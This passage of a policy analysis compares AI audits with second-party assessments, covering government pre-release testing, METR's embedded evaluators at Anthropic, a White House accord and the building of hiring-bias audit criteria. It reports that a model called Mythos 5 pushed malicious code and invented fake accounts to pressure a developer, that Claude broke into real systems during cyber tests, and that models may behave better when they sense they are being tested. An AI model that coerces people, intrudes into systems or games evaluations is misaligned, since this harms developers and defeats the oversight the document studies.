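In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described how the two bodies tested its systems. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a program that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and kept testing it after release. It found two security flaws that an attacker could combine with other techniques to take over a user's session about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological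 misuse, some of which led to changes.

Both were useful, but they look much more like second-party assessments than audits. The testers worked closely with the company, their findings were open-ended, and the public learned about them mostly from the company's account.

Government testers can also publish embarrassing findings. In July 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it. The institute and Anthropic each investigated and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training could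 explain it, but so could a greater awareness of being tested, in which case a good result would be much weaker evidence of how a model behaves in normal use.

A fixed set of criteria would probably not have included a check for whether a model invents people in order to bully a programmer. But outsiders can't easily tell what a model must do to satisfy a government tester. In September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, complained that the new federal framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential, and asked President Trump to release it. The framework supports a June 2026 executive order. CGTN (2026) reported that the same order set up a voluntary clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would find and fix software vulnerabilities, so here too the government both advises and examines.

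### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer host a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like that of employees. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, and a promise to do so means little if no outsider can check it. He compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

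Amodei's case for outside evaluation rests partly on the limits of what companies publish about themselves. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who can look around can examine more than the documents the company thought to supply.

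Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for other companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun work by mid-October, and the company was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and desks.

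Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial conditions, though a team that works on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices depends on the company slightly. Accenture is less clearly independent because it also sells its clients services built on Claude.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed two critics who fear that the evaluators would come to see things as the company does. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, imagines auditors who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

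*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. He also objects to the comparison with banks, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

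The second objection seems stronger than the social one. A bank can't dismiss a government supervisor for being difficult, whereas Anthropic adopted its arrangement voluntarily. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) repeated the company's word "permanent", but only a law could make the access permanent. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation. Such a law would bring the plan much closer to the banking model.

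Amodei offers three main safeguards. The evaluators get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They may publish what they find, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, confirms that the company can't veto publication. Anthropic may redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but it can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

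None of these safeguards directly addresses friendship between evaluators and developers. In supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they already knew, which suggests that rotating evaluators would help.

### What happened under the new terms

The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. The evaluators therefore did not simply adopt the company's view, though a few weeks is too short to test for capture.

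METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

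Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but not the November assessment. Even so, the October review appeared without redactions, while the November assessment was published without most of its best evidence, probably because its evaluators had seen far more. Deeper access gives evaluators a firmer basis for their conclusions but makes those conclusions harder for anyone else to check. Readers have to trust METR more than they would need to trust an auditor who publishes an impact ratio and the counts behind it.

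Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers examine anything. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR then came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

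Working as an insider may distort an evaluator's results. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, in which models given identical tasks tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with a staff account should probably repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

### Contact between staff and evaluators

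Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Employees therefore need to know what they may tell an evaluator, which was the subject of a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

The Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they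 feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company can have legitimate rules about how staff share secrets with an evaluator it works with, and an employee can break them in good faith. But if staff are unsure what the rules allow, they will probably say less to evaluators, whatever the contract allows. A written list of permitted contacts and topics, shared with the evaluator, would reduce this problem.

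### How the examples compare

On the five points, none of the main examples is purely an assessment or purely an audit.

| | METR's October review | METR's work inside Anthropic | Government testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom the work serves** | The public, and Anthropic as it revises its reports | The public and Anthropic | The government and the developer |
| **Where the criteria come from** | Anthropic's own claims | Anthropic's claims and thresholds, and METR's own questions | Mostly the testers' own judgement |
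| **Working relationship** | Fairly distant: METR read a confidential report | Very close: METR's staff work in the offices | Cooperative: the developer gives access and fixes problems |
| **Form of the result** | A reasoned judgement with criticisms | A reasoned judgement with criticisms | Open-ended findings |
| **Who sees it** | The public, subject to a veto that Anthropic did not use | The public, without much of the key evidence | The developer and the government; the public sees some of it |

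METR's work most resembles an audit in its purpose and publication, but its criteria and the form of its results are closer to those of an assessment. More independence would not change that, because there is no public standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather make the evidence public so that other people can help work out what the standards should be.

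### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The two-page text is available from the American Presidency Project, an online archive. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

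- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
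- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal obligations, but Trump called it morally binding. He also said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to be one of the accord's main messages.

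The White House has since added dates. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. (Reuters' list names SpaceX, which now includes xAI.)

The accord doesn't specify who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with examinations of very different quality. A company might even hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open. The words "auditor or evaluator" also leave it unclear whether the company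 is buying a verdict or advice, and the report goes to the board, with no clear duty to publish it. Unless a company chooses otherwise, the result could amount to a private second-party assessment.

### What an auditor could check in January

The deadlines put the auditors in place a month before the minimum standards. This order is defensible because an auditor needs time to learn how a company works, but any opinion given before the end of January will have to use other criteria.

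Some of the accord's terms are already precise enough to audit. An auditor can establish whether an internal team exists, whether the board committee has met and received reports, and whether the company closed the problems on its list. It is harder to establish whether the controls are "working." Suppose a company uses a program to flag dangerous actions by its internal AI agents. The auditor stages 200 such actions, and the program flags 150, a detection rate of 75% with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81%. The program would pass under a rule requiring 60% detection and fail under one requiring 90%. If the rule requires only that monitoring be effective, the auditor can report the detection rate but has no basis for deciding whether the program passes.

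Company policies could fill part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a developer's conduct with its stated policies, and Anthropic's policy contains thresholds that are supposed to trigger further precautions. These criteria are public, but the company being audited writes them and can change them. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Both changes may be justified, but an auditor should at least report what the old threshold was and whether the company would have crossed it. Company thresholds can also be too vague for an auditor to determine whether they have been crossed. Even with extensive confidential data, METR could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of them.

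State law provides criteria that a company can't change by itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. An auditor could check the dates of those reports against the company's internal records. The framework is also legally binding while it is in effect, though the company decides much of its content.

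These criteria may not last. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws. The proposal had not become law when AGORA collected it in July. If Congress adopted it, much would depend on the minimum standards due in January. The companies have promised to develop standards together, which suggests that they will have a large say in these. An auditor could then give a definite opinion on whether a company met a common standard, but the companies under audit would have helped decide how hard it was to meet.

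## How assessment findings become audit criteria

An auditor needs written criteria before giving a definite opinion. Hasan and colleagues argue that whoever writes them should study second-party assessments. Few laws say in detail what an algorithmic system must do, and assessors have been examining systems without a fixed checklist, so they are likely to come across problems that no law mentions yet.

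Assessment findings can inform both audit criteria and the guidelines for applying them. New York's hiring law specifies a measure, the impact ratio, but an auditor still has to decide which applicants count as "selected". An assessor who has watched recruiters use a hiring program may know which definition makes sense. Hasan and colleagues expect auditors to learn most from assessments while auditing is new and the technology keeps changing.

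They make the argument in a few sentences and don't describe a procedure. But a criterion has to fit many systems, let an auditor reach a clear answer, and come from someone other than the auditor. Those demands imply roughly six steps:

1. Collect similar findings from many clients.
2. Separate what is general from what is peculiar to one client.
3. Restate the general part as a condition that an auditor can observe.
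4. Name the evidence that would show whether a system meets the condition.
5. Try the draft on unfamiliar systems.
6. Have an independent body adopt the criterion and revise it over time.

### From page two to a criterion

In the invented hiring example, recruiters never read the second page of a ranking, where the program had put 60% of the qualified women and 10% of the qualified men. Suppose the assessors look back over 12 hiring programs they have examined for different clients. With eight of them, recruiters stopped reading at a point set by the software. That point was the end of the first page for five programs, a default filter that hid low scores for two, and a daily email listing the top ten applicants for one. With the other four, recruiters read every application, mostly because they received so few.

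In all eight cases, a default setting decided whose application a person read. The second page is specific to this program, and so is the harm to women, since another program might push older applicants down the ranking. The four exceptions show that a second page does no harm if recruiters open it. The criterion should therefore measure what recruiters do rather than ban a particular layout.

The assessors' remedy is also specific to the first client. They may have advised that client to put all qualified applicants in a single list, but another employer could solve the problem differently, and an auditor shouldn't fail that employer for doing so.

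The next step is to find wording that an auditor can apply. "The display shall not disadvantage qualified applicants" expresses the concern well, but two auditors could disagree endlessly about what it means. "The employer shall report the share of each group's applications that a person reviewed" is much easier to check. At the invented firm, recruiters reviewed 90% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women, so the impact ratio for review is 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44. Without this criterion, the vendor could argue that its program rejects nobody, count everyone it ranks as selected, and report a ratio of 1.00. (An auditor rarely knows who was qualified, so in practice the criterion would have to cover all applicants, which is cruder.)

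The best evidence that recruiters stop at the page break would be the software's own log of who opened which application. The criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for the New York law already require the company to list every setting that users can change, identify the ones that affect outcomes, and justify their default values. If page length is one of those settings, the auditor would learn that the page break exists, but would still need the log to find out that recruiters stop there.

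The assessors should then try the draft on programs they have never seen, because they may have fitted it too closely to the ones they know. One program might log an application as "opened" when a recruiter scrolls past it. Recruiters who know about the rule might click through page two in a minute without reading anything. In both cases the ratio would look perfect. The assessors could revise the draft to count an application as reviewed only if a person opened it and recorded a separate decision. They could also give the same records to two auditors. If the auditors disagree about five programs out of 20, the wording is probably too loose.

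After these changes, the criterion might look like this:

| | Requirement | Acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Criterion** | Where a program ranks, filters or displays applicants, the employer shall calculate impact ratios for review by a person, using the past 12 months' applications | The calculation, which the auditor repeats from the original records |
| **Meaning of "review"** | A person opened the application and recorded a separate decision on it | Activity logs and interviews with a sample of recruiters |
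| **Default settings** | The employer shall disclose and justify every default that affects which applications recruiters see | An export of the settings, with the dates of any changes |
| **Missing logs** | If there is no log, the employer shall count every application beyond the first screen as unreviewed | Screenshots and a session that the auditor observes |
| **Low ratios** | If a ratio is below 0.80, the employer shall explain why and state what it will change, if anything | A dated decision by the person responsible for the risk of bias |

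The rule on missing logs is deliberately harsh, to give employers a reason to keep logs. It would be unfair to a small firm that reads every application but doesn't log having done so, so a regulator might exempt employers with few applicants.

In the last step, a legislature, regulator or standards body should decide whether 0.80 is an acceptable ratio, and whether an employer with a lower one should have to do more than explain it. Assessors can report how often recruiters stop reading, but their experience can't settle these questions, which aren't technical. Whoever decides should first hear from applicants as well as vendors. They should also set a date for reviewing the criterion, because a ratio for human review may no longer measure anything important if employers start using AI agents to read every application.

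### The criteria for New York's hiring law

Lam and colleagues offer the clearest documented case of assessors turning their experience into criteria. They wrote 14 criteria in three groups, with 38 more detailed sub-criteria, based on the text of Local Law 144 and what they had learned by testing systems for bias and assessing their risks.

Eight of the criteria concern the impact ratio, which the law requires. Calculating the ratio involves many discretionary choices, including which tool, records and groups to analyse, and the criteria require the company to disclose and justify them. For example, a company may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, but it must justify this and still disclose the group's size and selection rate.

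Three criteria concern governance. Lam and colleagues had come to believe, partly from their own engagements, that companies can't effectively reduce a system's risks unless a designated body is responsible for them. They prefer a committee but accept one person. The company must show that this committee or person was already carrying out its duties before the audit began.

The remaining three criteria concern risk assessment, because a company can't choose a sensible test for bias unless it understands how people use the system and whom it affects. The company must have completed a risk assessment in the year before the audit is issued. The assessment must consider bias at every stage from design to use, and weigh the risks from the viewpoints of several affected groups.

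Local Law 144 explicitly requires only the calculation. Lam and colleagues added the other two groups because they think the ratio can't be trusted without them. A company could calculate its ratio correctly and still measure the wrong outcome, as the vendor with the ratio of 1.00 did.

Lam and colleagues link their audit criteria to earlier assessments, and four of them, including Hasan, also wrote the earlier paper on assessments. Both papers recommend considering affected groups broadly, weighing how likely and how severe each harm is, and giving someone the authority to act. But Lam and colleagues don't trace any criterion to a particular assessment. They also drew on published guidance, including the US Federal Reserve's rules on how banks should manage their models, so it is unclear which criteria they would have written without their experience as assessors.

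They tested the criteria against public information about hiring programs, and their firm has used the framework in audits since 2022. They admit that they couldn't foresee every program design, and that applying the criteria uncritically to a new one could cause problems.

No independent body has endorsed the added criteria, though. Criteria in a third-party audit should be independent of the auditor, but these were written by people who perform the audits. The calculation the law requires is a minimum, so auditors can ask for more. Employers can then hire an auditor who doesn't, and Lam and colleagues worry about this kind of opinion shopping. If the city adopted the governance and risk criteria, a careful auditor would no longer lose business by applying them.

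### What Singapore learned from its pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The government planned from the start to use these assessments to shape future standards for AI assurance, as its digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 33 participating organisations, about half of them based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. Twelve of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test had taken up much of the time. Many of the projects took a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

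Changi General Hospital used a program that summarised patients' medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The obvious test was to compare its recommendations with a doctor's. The testing firm SoftServe also checked the facts the program had extracted and worked out what medical guidelines would recommend based on them. This let the hospital see whether a wrong recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guidelines.

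The AI Verify Foundation drew the related lesson that testers should ask experts which errors would make an output unacceptable, and not rely on an average score. A standard measure of a summary's quality may give every fact the same weight, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps can be useless however good the rest is. Checking the polyp count is specific to colonoscopy summaries, but the lesson applies to other applications.

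The organisers did not ask to see the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit participants. They learned how firms test applications and what makes testing difficult, but without the results they could not learn how often the applications failed or which failures were most common. They also restricted the pilot to technical testing, so it could not produce governance criteria like those for New York.

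The foundation's parent body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), was already preparing guidance. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the draft drew on the pilot and that the public had four weeks to comment, until 25 June 2025. More than 60 companies gave feedback. IMDA published the final version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), in January. (Large language models, or LLMs, are the AI systems behind most chatbots.) The kit calls the pilot a rich source of insights, and a comparison of the two documents shows where IMDA used them.

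| What the pilot reported | What the 2026 guidance contains | How clear the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Testers chose risks either by working down from a full framework or by starting with what mattered to the organisation and the people affected | The same two methods, in nearly the same words | Very clear |
| PwC, one of the testing firms, warned that AI models used as judges should not replace human experts | The same warning, almost word for word | Very clear |
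| Testing the steps inside an application helped to locate errors | Tests of an application's components for each of five risks | Fairly clear, though programmers commonly test components anyway |
| 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding or producing test data | Advice on building datasets, with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic | Partial, because the guidance also credits Stanford University and Anthropic |
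| Unfair bias was a priority for a hiring tool | A fifth risk, bias in decisions, which the draft did not cover | Weak, because the guidance explains the addition by the growing use of generative AI for recommendations |

Breaking industry-specific rules was among the three risks that most concerned the organisations in the pilot, but it isn't one of the five risks in the guidance. Leaving it out of general guidance was probably sensible, since a bank and a hospital have different rules to follow.

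Guidance copied directly from practitioners can include their mistakes. In a guest article for the pilot report, the co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts are needed to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. IMDA's guidance repeats the figure. But if each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 10,000 prompts. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

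IMDA uses the number only to argue that brute-force testing may be impractical, and the correct number strengthens that argument. But an organisation that used IMDA's number as a target would have more than a one in three chance of missing a failure it thought it was almost certain to catch. An independent body should therefore check the findings it receives from assessors, including the arithmetic.

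The hiring tool, sold by the Taiwanese company MIND Interview, scores applicants' answers to interview questions. The testing firm Asenion invented candidates who gave identical answers and differed only in race and gender, then compared their results under the four-fifths rule. IMDA presents this as an example of how to test for bias. The method is a good way to find out whether a program reacts to an applicant's stated race or gender, but it can't show whether real men and women, who may phrase their answers differently, would receive different scores. A standards body turning the example into a criterion would have to decide which of these to measure, and might well want both.

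IMDA calls the guidance a first step towards codifying standards. It is voluntary, and IMDA rejects a universal pass mark, so each organisation sets its own threshold. An auditor therefore can't yet use the guidance to pass or fail a system, but parts of it could become criteria with little change. For instance, IMDA advises organisations to set their thresholds before testing, so that they can't adjust them to fit the results. An auditor could use dated records to check when a threshold was set, whatever the threshold was.

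### Secret findings and unusual clients

Confidentiality obstructs the first step. Hasan and colleagues had to invent their examples, so nobody else can check whether their lessons follow from the real cases. Some testing firms in Singapore were also reluctant to reveal too much about their methods. Assessment contracts could include a standard clause that lets the assessor send an independent body a short anonymous record of each serious finding. The record would state the type of system, the problem, how the assessor found it and how much harm it could do. In a market with only three vendors, readers might guess which one a record describes, so the body could wait until it had several similar findings before publishing anything.

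Even a complete set of findings may mislead, because companies that invite assessors are unusual. Suppose 20 out of 100 employers hire an assessor, and these are the more careful ones. Recruiters ignore the second page at five of the 20 (25%) and at 60 of the other 80 (75%), so the true figure is 65%. The assessors would report 25% and might conclude that the problem was too rare to need a criterion. The findings could instead overstate the problem if companies mostly hire assessors when they suspect something is wrong.

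Public consultation doesn't fully solve this, because respondents also choose to take part. A regulator with the power to demand access could test draft criteria on a random sample of systems, including some whose owners have never wanted an assessment. It could also use complaints, lawsuits and press investigations to look for problems outside the client list.

An earlier exercise in Singapore widened the evidence in another way. In late 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence brought together specialists from nine Asian countries in fields such as culture and linguistics. The specialists defined how stereotypes appear in their own countries, then tested language models for those stereotypes in their own languages. They found that cultural bias was not uncommon in everyday use, and IMDA says the exercise provided useful data for building new tests. A testing firm working in English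 for one client would probably have missed much of this bias.

### When a criterion becomes a checklist

Lam and colleagues warn that auditors may end up ticking boxes if a law's requirements are too restrictive. This could easily happen with the page-two finding. If the criterion mentioned pages, a vendor could pass the audit by replacing them with one continuous list, but recruiters might still stop after the first 25 names, and no applicant would be better off. Companies can also study published criteria to learn how to get around them. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own criteria but don't expect it to be an immediate problem.

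Wording the criterion around its purpose, as the table does with "review by a person", makes this harder. Auditors could also have a duty to report any serious problem they happen to notice outside the criteria, without letting it change the verdict. New assessments would then show where the criteria are out of date.

If audit criteria changed constantly, companies wouldn't have time to adapt and nobody could compare one year's results with the next. Reviewing the criteria on a fixed schedule, every two years or so, seems a reasonable compromise, with auditors reporting results on both the old and new measures for the first year.

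### Who should write the criteria

Companies know their systems best and must follow the rules, so there is a good case for consulting them, but they also benefit from lenient rules. Lam and colleagues consider the fear of corporate capture justified, and point out that independent boards set the standards in finance. However, they also report that industry has not yet widely adopted the AI criteria written by independent bodies. Because a standard protects people only if companies use it, companies have some bargaining power even when an independent body writes the criteria.

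IMDA's guidance shows whose input is easiest to collect. It groups the organisations it thanks into "industry" and "government and research institutions", and it also thanks individuals who contributed in a personal capacity. Patients, job applicants and other people the applications affect have no category of their own, although some of the individuals may have had them in mind.

Their absence matters because experts can't settle every question on technical grounds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A program selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, regardless of sex.

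| | Qualified and selected | Unqualified and selected | Total selected | Share of those selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| **Women** | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |

The program makes errors at the same rate for both sexes, so by one common definition it is fair. But the impact ratio is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64, well below four fifths, and the program's choice of a man is much more likely to be correct than its choice of a woman. IMDA notes that no system can satisfy every desirable measure of fairness, and leaves the choice of measure to the organisation. That is reasonable advice for a company that wants to improve its own product, but in an audit it would let the auditee choose the test it was most likely to pass.

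A public body should therefore make the choice and explain it. Assessors and companies should supply evidence about what goes wrong and what auditors can measure. The body could publish its drafts, the comments it received and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. It could also pay representatives of affected people to take part, since affected people rarely have compliance staff to represent them. This process would be slower than letting the industry write its own rules, but it would make it easier to see when a company had persuaded the body to weaken a rule.

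### Authors who sell both services

The people with the most relevant experience often sell related services. Lam and colleagues disclose that they all work for a for-profit business, write as consultants and auditors as well as researchers, and have a business interest in widespread auditing. Their criteria require a company to have a recent risk assessment, which their firm, BABL AI, also sells. They give good reasons for the requirement, and a company may do the assessment itself. But the criteria alone don't show whether an author without such a business would have included the requirement.

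The same issue arises in Singapore. Testing firms in the pilot called for common standards and for accreditation of firms like themselves. Both would probably help customers, though accreditation could also keep out new competitors. IMDA's case study of a test by PRISM Eval states that the firm's tool "reliably targets any unwanted or risky behaviour", which sounds more like advertising than a finding. BABL AI is also among the companies IMDA thanks for their help.

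It would be better to let assessment firms propose criteria but not vote on them than to exclude them, which would lose most of the experience that makes assessments worth studying. The firms should also have to declare which of their proposals would create demand for their own services. The criteria should accept equally good evidence from a company's own staff or from a rival firm, and should never require a particular firm's tool. If a criterion calls for a risk assessment, the firm that carried it out should not then audit the same client.

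## How assessors use earlier audits

Hasan and colleagues write that an assessor can build on a client's earlier audit by giving broader advice than the auditor could, and by helping the client prepare for the next audit and respond to the auditor's requests. They don't discuss how much of the earlier audit an assessor can reuse to save the client money without missing new faults.

### What an audit report contains

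A good audit report describes the system for the assessor, including what the program does, which data it uses and who is responsible for it. It also shows which evidence an independent party has verified. If the auditor recalculated a selection rate from the original records, the assessor doesn't need to do so again for the same applicants. The assessor can start with the criteria that the system failed to meet, and can use the stated scope to identify what the audit didn't cover.

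The yearly audits of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act are useful examples because the reports are public. X (2025) published an audit report covering 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, with an appendix on the auditor's test procedures, their timing and their results. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) on its app store, Google Play, includes a list of the obligations that the company's managers believe it meets. An assessor should keep this list separate from the auditor's findings because the managers' claims need to be tested.

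The auditor's method also affects what an assessor can reuse. In a controls-based test, the auditor checks whether a company's procedure works, such as requiring a bias test before each release. In a substantive test, the auditor checks results, such as last year's selection rates. Evidence that a procedure works is more likely to hold for the next version than a good result from the last one. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which compares the reports on 23 platforms and search engines, found that only some auditors listed their method for each obligation. An assessor may therefore have to ask the client for the details.

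### Deciding how far to rely on an audit

An assessor needs to know which version of the system the auditor examined, and when. Version numbers don't reliably show how much a system has changed, because a vendor can retrain a ranking model without changing the number, and can also issue a new number for a small interface change such as moving a button.

The data in an earlier audit may also be unlike the client's. Some New York hiring audits used randomly generated scores or records pooled from several employers, and an assessor could learn little from either about how a program treats one employer's applicants.

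Auditors can reach the same verdict by different standards. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares audits of eight platforms on their duty to let users declare that a post is advertising. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others.

Even a clear criterion may allow some failures. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), its auditor, EY, required procedures for several duties to work for at least 95% of the year, with an error rate of no more than 5%. If a platform sent a million notices under such a rule, 50,000 could be wrong and the platform might still pass, but an assessor trying to reduce harm would want to know about those errors.

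If the auditor gave only limited assurance, the assessor should repeat more of the tests.

Finally, assessors ask what has changed since the audit, including changes outside the software. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how platforms should protect minors, and KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for that duty. A platform that passed an audit in 2024 could therefore fail one now, even if the platform itself hasn't changed.

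### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

In this invented example, version 3.1 of a hiring program passed an audit 14 months ago. To pass, it needed an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for each sex and each racial group among an employer's applicants for customer-service jobs. The auditor gave reasonable assurance after recalculating the ratios from the original records. The employer now runs version 3.4, also uses it for warehouse jobs, and has hired an assessor.

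The assessor asks the vendor for a list of changes. Version 3.2 had a new screen layout, version 3.3 had a retrained ranking model, and version 3.4 could read applications in more languages. The assessor can then go through the audit item by item.

| | What the audit established about version 3.1 | What the assessor does about version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the applicants' data** | The auditor checked the company's description against the software | Reuses the description after checking it against the list of changes |
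| **Responsibility for bias** | A named manager could suspend the program | Confirms that this manager, or a successor, still can |
| **Missing data** | The race of 12% of applicants was unknown, and the auditor recommended better records | Checks whether the employer has improved its records |
| **Sex and race, customer-service jobs** | Every ratio was at least 0.80 | Retests, because the vendor retrained the model |
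| **Sex and race, warehouse jobs** | Nothing | Tests for the first time |
| **Disability** | Nothing | Examines for the first time |
| **How recruiters use the ranking** | Nothing | Interviews recruiters and reads the activity logs |

The old audit is useful even for the items that need retesting. If the vendor has kept version 3.1 and the employer has kept the records, the assessor can run both versions on both sets of applications. The customer-service records cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the warehouse records cover 400 men and 100 women. Both versions select 30% of the men in each set.

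| | Women selected, customer service | Impact ratio | Women selected, warehouse | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 3.1** | 270 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 19 of 100 | 0.63 |
| **Version 3.4** | 267 of 1,000 | 0.89 | 18 of 100 | 0.60 |

The new kind of job made a large difference, and the new software added little to it. (For version 3.4 in the warehouse, the z-statistic is about 2.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation.) The audit of version 3.1 was still correct, because it never covered warehouse jobs. Without the old version and records for comparison, the assessor might have blamed the update and told the employer to reverse it, which would have helped very few people.

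Assessors need a different method for disability, because employers rarely record it and it covers so many conditions that a single ratio for disabled applicants could hide serious problems. The assessor could ask people with different disabilities to try the application process, and could check how the program treats a gap in employment caused by illness. The audit provides no evidence on this, so passing it doesn't show that the program treats disabled applicants fairly.

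The recruiters' behaviour needs attention because version 3.2 has a new layout. If the old screen showed 50 applicants and the new one shows 20, recruiters may now overlook people they used to read about. An assessor interested only in the ranking model could ignore the layout change.

### Advice that goes beyond the audit

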